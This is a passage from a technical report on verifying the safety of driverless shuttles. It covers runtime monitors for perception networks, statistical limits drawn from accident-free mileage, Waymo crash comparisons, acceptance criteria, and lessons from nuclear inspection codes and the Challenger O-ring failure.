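Many monitors for neural networks do out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from the training data. Networks tend to do worse on such inputs, but Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that unfamiliar data can be harmless and familiar data dangerous. A pedestrian in a bright purple coat may look unlike anyone in the training images and still be easy to detect, while the detector may miss an adult in ordinary clothes half hidden behind a parked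 van.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the range of possible gaps with a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain the detector was designed for. A rare European sign is inside that domain but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training. A monitor that compares images with the training set may flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag a sign that appears often in the training set, even if the network failed to learn it.

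In experiments reported in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by how many of the network's wrong answers it rejects.

### Monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used that standard on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first of their three monitors checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range engineers designed the system for. The second flags an image whose brightness, colour saturation, level of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third flags values inside the network that fall outside the ranges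 associated with correct detections.

The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table shows percentages calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Unusual image | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Unusual internal values | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

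A monitor that rejected 19% of images at random would catch 19% of the errors on average, so the unusual-image monitor did barely better than chance. The monitor that looked inside the network did about twice as well as chance. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but about three-quarters of their alarms were false. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

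The second experiment, with artificially degraded images, shows both kinds of mismatch. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, but the unusual-image monitor rejected 95%. With a medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39%, and the monitor caught only about one in six of those errors. The monitors were deliberately simple. Better measures of how unusual an image is might detect the blur, but they would still flag fog when the network could handle it.

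### Monitors for missed people

A monitor can also learn directly from a detector's mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) trained such a monitor on images labelled by whether a widely used detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a large general-purpose vision network's description of the same image, and treats disagreement between the two as a warning.

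The detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. It found 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted, with the monitor's threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of safe images. Using three standard out-of-distribution methods instead raised the figure only to about 65%. These methods were little better than guessing at separating safe images from unsafe ones, with AUC scores of 0.52 to 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor.

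The monitor helped less on new kinds of images. It raised the share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2% on average across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Zimmermann and colleagues claim about 85% for new kinds of images as well in their conclusion, but their own results contradict this. Bad weather is the most relevant of these conditions for a shuttle, and there the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, which adds a delay that they leave to future work.

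Even a 5% false alarm rate would be too high for the shuttles. If 5% of encounters set off a false alarm, the fleet would have about 5,500 false alarms a day, or one per shuttle every 20 miles. A detector that performs as it did at release misses about 11 people a day, so even if the monitor caught every miss, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. If each alarm stopped the shuttle, it would stop about once an hour, and a driver behind might not expect it.

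Monitors of whole driving systems have also had limited success. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested several on 100 driving cases, nine of them unsafe. The existing monitors used for comparison flagged between zero and four of the nine unsafe cases. With so few unsafe cases, detecting four of nine is compatible with a true detection rate from about 14% to 79%.

Some monitors don't depend on what things look like. Sena Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. A shuttle could use lidar in the same way to brake for a canopy rider the camera missed, even though no engineer had ever seen a canopy scooter. But such a rule can't distinguish a rider from a floating plastic bag, and it fails if the lidar doesn't detect the obstacle.

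### Delay, cost and blind spots

The change of uniforms allows a comparison. The first two methods in the table use the same number of reviewed encounters a year.

| | Yearly inspection | Daily review | Onboard monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after the change | Six months on average, plus the reviewing | About seven weeks | A fraction of a second, if it reacts at all |
| Additional misses before an alarm | About 5,000 | About 1,300 | Anything from almost none to all of them |
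| Yearly cost | 7,850 hours of reviewing | The same | Computing power and false stops |
| Main blind spot | Whatever happens between inspections | Faults too small to move the overall miss rate | Dangerous images that look ordinary |

Daily review is clearly better than yearly inspection for this change, and it uses the same number of labels. But yearly inspectors can do things that a daily sample does not, such as testing the camera against a target, staging encounters with unusual vehicles, or searching a year's recordings for one kind of rider. Of the three methods, only an onboard monitor might prevent the first miss from becoming a collision. As long as the random daily sample continues, the operator could also use the monitor's alarms to choose clips for the reviewers, who can tolerate far more false alarms than passengers can.

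The monitor also needs inspecting. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, note that monitors of neural networks track proxies for performance because the correct answers are unavailable in service. They recommend testing a monitor before deployment, logging its verdicts and recalibrating it at set intervals as part of normal maintenance.

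A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has detected no faults, so monitors need a proof test like the backup brake circuit's. Technicians could put a hazed cover over the lens and check that the alarm goes off. They should do this after every software update as well as on schedule, because an update could disable the monitor across the whole fleet.

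## What an accident-free record shows

Reviewing 157,000 encounters is expensive, and an operator may prefer to point to the fleet's record. Suppose nobody has died in a crash involving a shuttle in five years and 200 million miles. The operator might argue that somebody would have died by now if the design assumptions had become false. The strength of this argument depends on how many deaths an unsafe fleet would have had, and on whether the coming year will resemble the past five.

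### The rule of three

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths in M miles is then e^(−rM). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−rM) = 0.05, which gives r = ln 20 / M ≈ 3/M

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the zero-defect sampling formula with miles in place of items. The bound rises to about 4.7/M after one death and 6.3/M after two.

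In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this kind of calculation to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars matched that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough.

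The shuttles' 200 million miles without a death give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (Fox 32 Chicago) gives the latest American figure, an early estimate of 1.02 for that half-year. NHTSA (2026) estimated 1.10 for all of 2025. Both figures are below the bound, so the shuttles' record does not show that they are as safe as human drivers. A fleet with a rate of 1.02 would have about two deaths in 200 million miles on average, and a 13% chance of none. To lower the bound to 1.02, the operator would need about 294 million miles in total without a death, which would take more than two further years.

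Even that comparison would be rough, because the national figure includes motorways and the shuttles never exceed 25 mph. Human drivers may well have a lower death rate on such slow streets, and it would take more miles to show that the shuttles match a lower rate.

These figures also hold only if the detector stayed the same for five years. If the manufacturer had replaced the weights every six weeks, each version would have driven about 4.6 million miles. A clean record over that distance gives an upper bound of 65 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 60 times the human rate.

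The record is also weak evidence of how well the detector works. If the shuttles had one encounter per mile and missed 1 person in 10,000, the miss rate at release, they missed about 20,000 people in five years, and nobody died. Even three times that miss rate might not have caused a death, so the operator still has to count misses in labelled encounters.

### Proven in use

Safety standards accept operating experience as evidence. Under what engineers call a "proven in use" argument, a component that has worked for long enough in one product may go into another with less evidence than a new design would need. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, list IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50129 among those that allow this. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, has a similar provision for existing software.

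Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 2020 paper, said in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the statistics behind such arguments assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, including the environment and the pattern of driving. A frozen detector meets the requirement for an unchanged system better than most software does. But canopy scooters change the environment, so the assumption fails even if nobody modifies the shuttle.

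The record also has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a safety monitor that either allows or blocks a planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. The 95% upper bound on the rate of missed dangers is then 1.3 in 10,000. If the log recorded only "four errors", all four might have been missed dangers, and the bound would be 1.8 in 10,000. They show that even cautious attempts to use such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

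### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three leaves out everything the engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible death rate before the driving began. The driving record is then used to update these probabilities. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when deaths are rare, the details invented to complete it can determine the answer.

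Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Littlewood, Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed it, at first for equipment that had never failed in testing, such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor makes a few statements that evidence can support. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those statements gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to vehicles, which do sometimes crash. Their assessor supplies three numbers:

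- ε, the engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers
- θ, the prior confidence that the vehicle meets this goal
- a floor, which is the lowest conceivable rate, since a tyre can burst even on a perfectly driven car

The second number is the hardest to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. A simple backup that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning would help, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

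Let p be the death rate the assessor wants to rule out exceeding. If there are no deaths in n miles, the least favourable prior puts the share θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, where a clean record is easiest to explain. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues compare their method with Kalra and Paddock's. For the target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a goal 100 times lower and a prior confidence of 90%, their formula requires 69 million miles for 95% confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With a prior confidence of 50%, it requires 273 million, so the prior barely reduces the mileage. The 95% also has a different meaning in each calculation. In Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation, it means that a fleet at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of driving that far without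 a death. In the Bayesian calculation, it means that the assessor considers it 95% probable that the rate is within the limit.

The table applies the same formula to the shuttles, with the current human rate of 1.02 as the limit.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Confidence after 4.6 million miles | Confidence after 200 million miles | Miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 46% | 509 million |
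| 50% | 51% | 88% | 292 million |
| 90% | 90.4% | 98.5% | 74 million |

When prior confidence in a system's safety is 90%, five accident-free years with the same weights make a strong case that it is safe. Six accident-free weeks add less than half a percentage point to that confidence, so almost all the confidence in a new version has to come from the tests before its release.

A single death raises the distance needed for Kalra and Paddock's target from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the classical calculation requires 435 million after one death. The increase is so large because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the floor, for which Zhao and colleagues suggest a value such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A vehicle that safe would almost never be in a fatal crash, so the death is strong evidence for the other 10%. An operator who adopts the method because it requires fewer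 miles should know in advance that one death reverses this advantage.

### When the vehicle or the street changes

Miles driven before an update are direct evidence only about the old version of the vehicle. Zhao and colleagues therefore use two unknown rates, one for before the update and one for after. The assessor has to state how confident they are in a particular relationship between the two rates, for example that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

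Suppose the assessor is 98.5% confident that the old weights met the target and 99% confident that the new ones are at least as safe. The combined doubt is at most 2.5%, so the assessor can be at least 97.5% confident that the new weights meet the target. But with an update every six weeks, doubts of 1% each could add up to 8 or 9 percentage points in a year, and the miles driven between updates would do little to reduce them.

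Bishop and colleagues proposed a way to limit the risk in the meantime, which Salako and Muhammad call confidence bootstrapping. The operator makes claims only about a limited period ahead, releases the vehicle in stages, and extends the claims as safe operation accumulates. For example, new weights might go into 50 shuttles first. In six weeks those would drive only about 230,000 miles, which limits both the harm from a bad version and what the operator can learn.

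The same mathematics applies to a change of environment. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that moves to less stressful conditions, where the assessor has some reason to expect a rate no higher than before. An operator can study a new route before opening it, but has no such chance when scooters with canopies start appearing on an existing route.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the largest published record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark is the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

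| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

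The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the benchmark as known, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

That benchmark comes from police records. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

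All six outcomes in the table have enough data to show a clear difference from the average human driver, but some narrower categories do not. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against a benchmark of 13, and the difference is not statistically significant. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to settle the dispute over whether they are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the crashes by the miles and got a rate above the national average of about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. But the 95% interval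 for two events in that distance runs from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be far below the national average or several times above it.

The two rates also count different things. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. The national method gives one death per 200 miles, but each car was in a fatal crash after 100 miles. The other car in a Waymo collision usually isn't Waymo's, so dividing Waymo's fatal crashes by its own miles makes it look worse than the national method would. Phil Koopman, who co-wrote the definition of safety performance indicators used earlier in this report, estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

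### An independent check and its critics

Waymo produced most of the published analysis, though it releases its crash list and mileage for others to use. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the results but concedes that outside analysis would be better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published an outside analysis in July 2026.

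IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Per mile, the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury result is close to Waymo's own, so the company's choice of method probably did not produce the advantage.

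Other criticisms concern what the average covers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objects to comparing slow city driving with human driving in general. Waymo's exclusion of motorways partly answers this, but it also means the results do not apply to motorways. Koopman points out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. That cannot explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much remote staff contribute. If they contribute a lot, the record reflects their work as well as the cars' performance, and a change in staffing could affect it.

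The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers and found that Waymo's rate of deadly or serious crashes was 1.5 times as high. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one of the three Waymo crashes behind this figure began when a Tesla doing 98 mph hit a queue at a red light and pushed another car into an empty Waymo. Even if all three crashes should be counted, there are so few that the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4.

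Liu and Koopman also object to pooling miles from different software versions. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that it tests each release separately. Both are right, because the pooled record shows whether Waymo's service has prevented injuries so far, and a regulator deciding about next month's software also needs the release tests.

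### A shift that began last month

The same problem arises when conditions on the street change but the software does not. Suppose the shuttles' true death rate was 0.5 per 100 million miles until last month, when a new kind of vehicle raised it tenfold. The fleet drives 3.3 million miles a month, so the expected number of deaths in the first month would be 0.17. There would be a 37% chance of no deaths in the first six months, in which case the operator could still report five and a half years without a death.

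An operator could instead look only at recent miles and count outcomes that are more common than deaths. If the shuttles had injury crashes at Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, they would have about seven in three months. If the rate doubled, they would have about 13. At the original rate, chance would produce 13 or more in only one three-month period in 50. A shorter window would reveal an increase sooner, but it would contain fewer crashes, so its alarms would be less reliable.

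Waymo's fleet drives enough for a three-month record to be informative. Waymo's figures through March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles, and subtracting them from the June edition leaves 50.7 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about eight serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo apparently had none. By the rule of three, its rate in that quarter was at least 60% below the human benchmark. The subtraction is rough because the published numbers are rounded and late police reports could add a crash. The shuttle fleet would need 15 months to drive 50.7 million miles.

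Near misses are even more frequent. An operator might count every time a shuttle and a person would have collided within one second if neither had changed course. If the fleet normally has 300 a month, chance moves the total by about 17 either way, so a rise to 360 would stand out within a month. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining near misses with tests and field data, and calculating a separate confidence for each kind of situation. Thousands of easy encounters at noon would then no longer hide a poor record with canopy riders.

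Near misses are a useful warning only if they rise and fall with crashes, which the operator has to establish. A more cautious braking setting could reduce near misses with pedestrians while causing more rear-end collisions. Near misses are also hard to identify. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model. The count also has to come from lidar or reviewed video, because the detector's log leaves out the people it missed.

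Companies that test self-driving cars have long published a related number, how often a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety decisions. The number can fall because the software improves, but also because drivers become more trusting or the routes get easier.

Outsiders can do little of this checking. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Its president, David Harkey, said that current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, which does not require mileage. This method can reveal an unusual share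 of one kind of crash, but it would not detect a doubling of every kind, because the mix would stay the same.

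## Acceptance criteria and what follows a failed inspection

To decide whether to send a particular shuttle out this morning, a technician needs more than a clean accident record. The technician needs an acceptance criterion, which is the stated result at which an inspected item passes or fails. Premise 6 of the inspection argument is that the pass mark follows from what safety requires, and that repair restores the item. The brake pads meet both conditions, because the 3 mm minimum comes from braking trials and a replacement pad restores the original 12 mm thickness. The pedestrian detector's limit of 2 misses in 10,000 encounters needs a longer derivation, and the detector is also harder to repair.

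### Condition, function and risk

An acceptance criterion can limit a part's condition, such as the length of a crack or the blur in a camera's images. It can also limit how badly the part performs its function, such as its miss rate, or limit risk, usually measured in deaths or injuries per hour or per mile.

Engineers start with a limit on risk, because risk is what matters to people on the street, and derive the other acceptance limits from it. Measuring risk directly would take years of driving by the fleet, whereas condition is the easiest criterion to measure. A technician can check a lens for blur in minutes, but a limit on blur makes sense only if more blur would cause too many missed detections.

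Suppose the shuttles' safety case allows one death in 10 million hours of driving and assigns half of that to people the detector misses. The shuttles average 20 mph and have one encounter per mile, or 20 an hour. The engineers then estimate what follows a miss, here with invented figures:

- In 1 miss out of 100, lidar also fails to stop the shuttle.
- In 1 of 40 such cases, the shuttle hits the person. In the others, the person steps back or was not quite in the way.
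- 1 in 20 of these collisions is fatal.

Multiplying the three figures gives one death per 80,000 misses. If m is the miss rate, then

20 × m × 1/80,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which gives m = 0.0002

The design limit is 2 misses in 10,000. To turn this into a limit on blur, the engineers can blur the release test images in steps and count the misses at each step. Suppose the miss rate is 1.0 in 10,000 with a new lens, 1.6 when the contrast has fallen to 80%, and 2.6 at 70%. With a contrast limit of 80%, the fleet stays below 2.0 even if every lens is at its limit. This leaves a margin of 0.4 in 10,000 for changes on the street, which canopy riders would use up if they reached 0.08% of encounters.

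The lidar figure is the weakest step because it assumes that camera and lidar rarely fail together, and heavy rain can impair both. If lidar also failed in 1 of every 10 of the detector's misses, the limit would have to be 0.2 in 10,000, and even the detector as released would exceed it. The operator can check the lidar figure against the fleet's record. At its release rate, the detector would have missed about 20,000 people in five years, which implies about five collisions under the original estimate and about 50 under the worse one. Deaths would be a poorer check, because even the worse estimate implies only 2.5, with an 8% chance of none.

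The limit on blur is also uncertain, because artificial blur may not resemble real wear. The engineers have to remeasure it after every software update.

### How much risk is acceptable

No experiment can establish the figure of one death in 10 million hours at the top of the derivation. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* treats "safe enough" as an argument as well as a number, and several kinds of argument are in use.

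The simplest criterion is that the machine should be no worse than a human driver, but this doesn't specify which driver. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a shuttle could match it and still be much worse than a careful driver.

Positive risk balance goes slightly further and requires the machine to do better than human drivers overall. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that this criterion is getting the most attention for automated driving. The criterion permits trade-offs between groups. If the shuttles prevented ten deaths among car passengers and caused four among wheelchair users, the balance would be positive, but the wheelchair users would have reason to object.

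A fixed numerical target avoids the comparison with human drivers. The target in the derivation, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, comes from European rules. At 20 mph it equals 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about half the American rate of 1.02 for human drivers. Because the target is set per hour, it allows more deaths per mile at lower speeds, reaching 1.0 per 100 million miles at 10 mph. The shuttles drive 2 million hours a year, so showing with 95% confidence that they meet the target would take 15 years without a death. The target is therefore more useful for deriving other limits than for direct use in an inspection.

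The most common wording in safety standards is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry white paper that calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the given context. The white paper also makes acceptable risk depend partly on what the developing company accepts. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* objects that this seems to give developers too much influence.

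European law defines unreasonable risk more specifically. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as an overall risk to passengers and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in similar services and situations within the same operational design domain. This is equivalent to the no-worse-than-human criterion. Because the definition concerns overall risk, it allows the risk to one group to rise if the risk to another falls.

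Under the regulation, manufacturers define the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indicative figure for bringing such vehicles to market, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated parking. It didn't change the definition or the annex containing the footnote, so the indicative figure appears to remain in the current consolidated text.

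All these criteria concern averages. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends combining such "global" criteria with scenario-based ones, which limit the risk in particular situations. The European regulation also includes some scenario-based criteria. For instance, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a cyclist in plain view who crosses its path at up to 15 km/h. That test would not cover a canopy scooter crossing at 15 mph (24 km/h). Scenario-based criteria protect small groups better than averages do, but only in the scenarios listed.

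*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with people who test automated driving systems at several companies. They described how hard it is to define "safe enough", and none reported a generally effective solution.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria the company uses. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), these criteria apply to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

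Some criteria compare the software with people. In simulated conflicts that another road user starts, the software has to match or beat a reference driver, for example a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. The company also predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often a car stops where it should not or delays other vehicles. Several concern the engineering process, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known bug within the scope of the release.

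Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the evaluation begins, but Favarò and colleagues do not report the targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the method behind BMW's traffic-jam system but warns that the numbers in its examples are not always realistic. Outsiders can therefore learn the companies' methods but not the thresholds they apply.

The final decision also involves judgement. Favarò and colleagues think it is currently impossible to combine all the risks into one figure, so Waymo weighs the results qualitatively. No criterion formally outranks the others. Specialists report on each one, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board decides. A release with a weak result on one criterion might still pass, though single events have blocked releases.

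The Safety Board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude operation in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or cap the total mileage and divide it among cities. A mileage cap limits the expected number of injuries even if the predicted rate is wrong. The shuttle operator could apply the same conditions after a failed inspection.

### What the nuclear code allows after a failure

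A part that fails inspection can sometimes stay in service. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for inspecting the pressure vessels and pipes of nuclear plants, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has incorporated into its regulations. An inspector who finds a flaw compares its size with the limit in a table. If the flaw is within the limit, the part stays in service. If it is larger, the owner can repair or replace the part, or try to show by analysis that it is safe for a stated period.

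The analysis has to predict how large the flaw will be at the end of that period. For thick steel vessels in normal operation, a basic rule is that the predicted flaw must be less than a tenth of the size at which the vessel would fracture. The same rule would set a limit of 4 mm for the crack in the airliner's skin, taking 40 mm as the critical size. A 2 mm crack could then stay for about 6,300 flights, roughly half the number it needs to reach 40 mm. The nuclear plant's owner also has to check the prediction by examining the flaw again in each of the next three inspection periods.

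Owners can also restrict a part's use. Lowering the stress by 10%, for example, slows crack growth by about a third under the crack-growth law used for the airliner. If analysis, repair and restriction are all insufficient, the owner has to withdraw the part.

Acceptance after analysis is legitimate because it is based on a known rate of growth, includes a margin and has an end date. Without these, it can become a habit of accepting whatever the last inspection found.

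### Challenger's O-rings

After each flight of NASA's space shuttle, ships recovered its two solid-fuel boosters from the sea, and engineers took them apart and inspected the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between segments. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but inspectors found that it had eroded them on the second flight, in 1981, and on several later ones.

NASA's engineers analysed the damage to the shuttle's O-rings and judged it acceptable. In one case, gas had eroded about a third of a ring's radius, while tests suggested that a ring would still seal until the damage was a full radius deep. NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning because a safety factor is a margin against expected loads, and the rings were not supposed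 to erode at all. The erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint well enough to predict how deep the damage would be next time.

After a ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal in April 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for every later flight. On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off in much colder weather than any earlier flight. Cold rubber takes longer to seal. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and all seven people on board died.

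The inspections had repeatedly found the flaw and collected evidence about temperature. The commission found damaged rings after every launch below 61°F, but after only four of 21 launches in warmer weather. The failure was in the acceptance criterion, which moved from allowing no erosion to allowing as much as previous flights had survived. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

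The shuttle operator could make the same mistake by raising the limit on the miss rate from 2 to 3 in 10,000 because nobody had been hurt at a rate of 2.5. A higher limit might be justified, but the operator should be able to name the figure in the derivation that has changed. For example, if a new lidar fails in only 1 of every 150 misses instead of 1 in 100, the limit can rise to 3 in 10,000.

### Options for a failed detector

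Each of the nuclear owner's options has an equivalent for the pedestrian detector.

| For a flawed vessel | For the detector | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Accept after analysis | Show that other safeguards cover the extra misses until a set date | The detector misses the same people |
| Repair or replace | Retrain the network | The new weights may have new faults |
| Restrict use | Narrow the operational design domain or add a guard | Some streets lose their service, or every trip gets slower |
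| Withdraw | Stop the fleet | Passengers have to travel some other way |

Suppose an inspection finds 2.2 misses in 10,000, of which canopy riders account for 1.2. On a test track, lidar fails to stop the shuttle for a canopy rider in 1 in 200 cases, half as often as the derivation assumes. Each missed canopy rider then adds half the usual risk, so the total is equivalent to 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 ordinary misses, which is acceptable. But if the number of canopy riders doubles every four months, the total will reach 2.0 in about three months, so the acceptance must end before then. The operator would also need about 600 trials without a failure to establish the 1 in 200 rate with 95% confidence.

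Narrowing the operational design domain works well if the problem is concentrated in one area. Suppose canopy riders make up 0.32% of encounters, which puts the miss rate at 2.6, and 80% of them are in a waterfront district with 10% of the fleet's encounters. If the shuttles avoid that district, the miss rate falls to about 1.4. The operator can make this change in a day but has to keep counting canopy riders, because the scooters will spread.

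A guard is a separate safeguard that limits the harm when the detector fails. A simple one is a lower speed, since a shuttle at 15 mph stops in about 9 metres instead of 21. Another is a rule that makes the shuttle brake for any solid object lidar finds in its path. Neither improves the detector, so the operator has to judge a guard by its effect on risk.

Waymo has restricted how its cars operate while it works on a repair. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later it decided on a recall, while the final remedy was still in development. In June, the company recalled 3,871 systems because cars could enter closed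 motorway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted motorway driving until it could update the software.

### New weights are a new design

Fitting a new brake pad returns the wheel to a state that engineers have already approved. Retraining a detector cannot do that, because the approved weights are the ones that failed. It produces a new detector, and evidence about the old one does not automatically apply to it.

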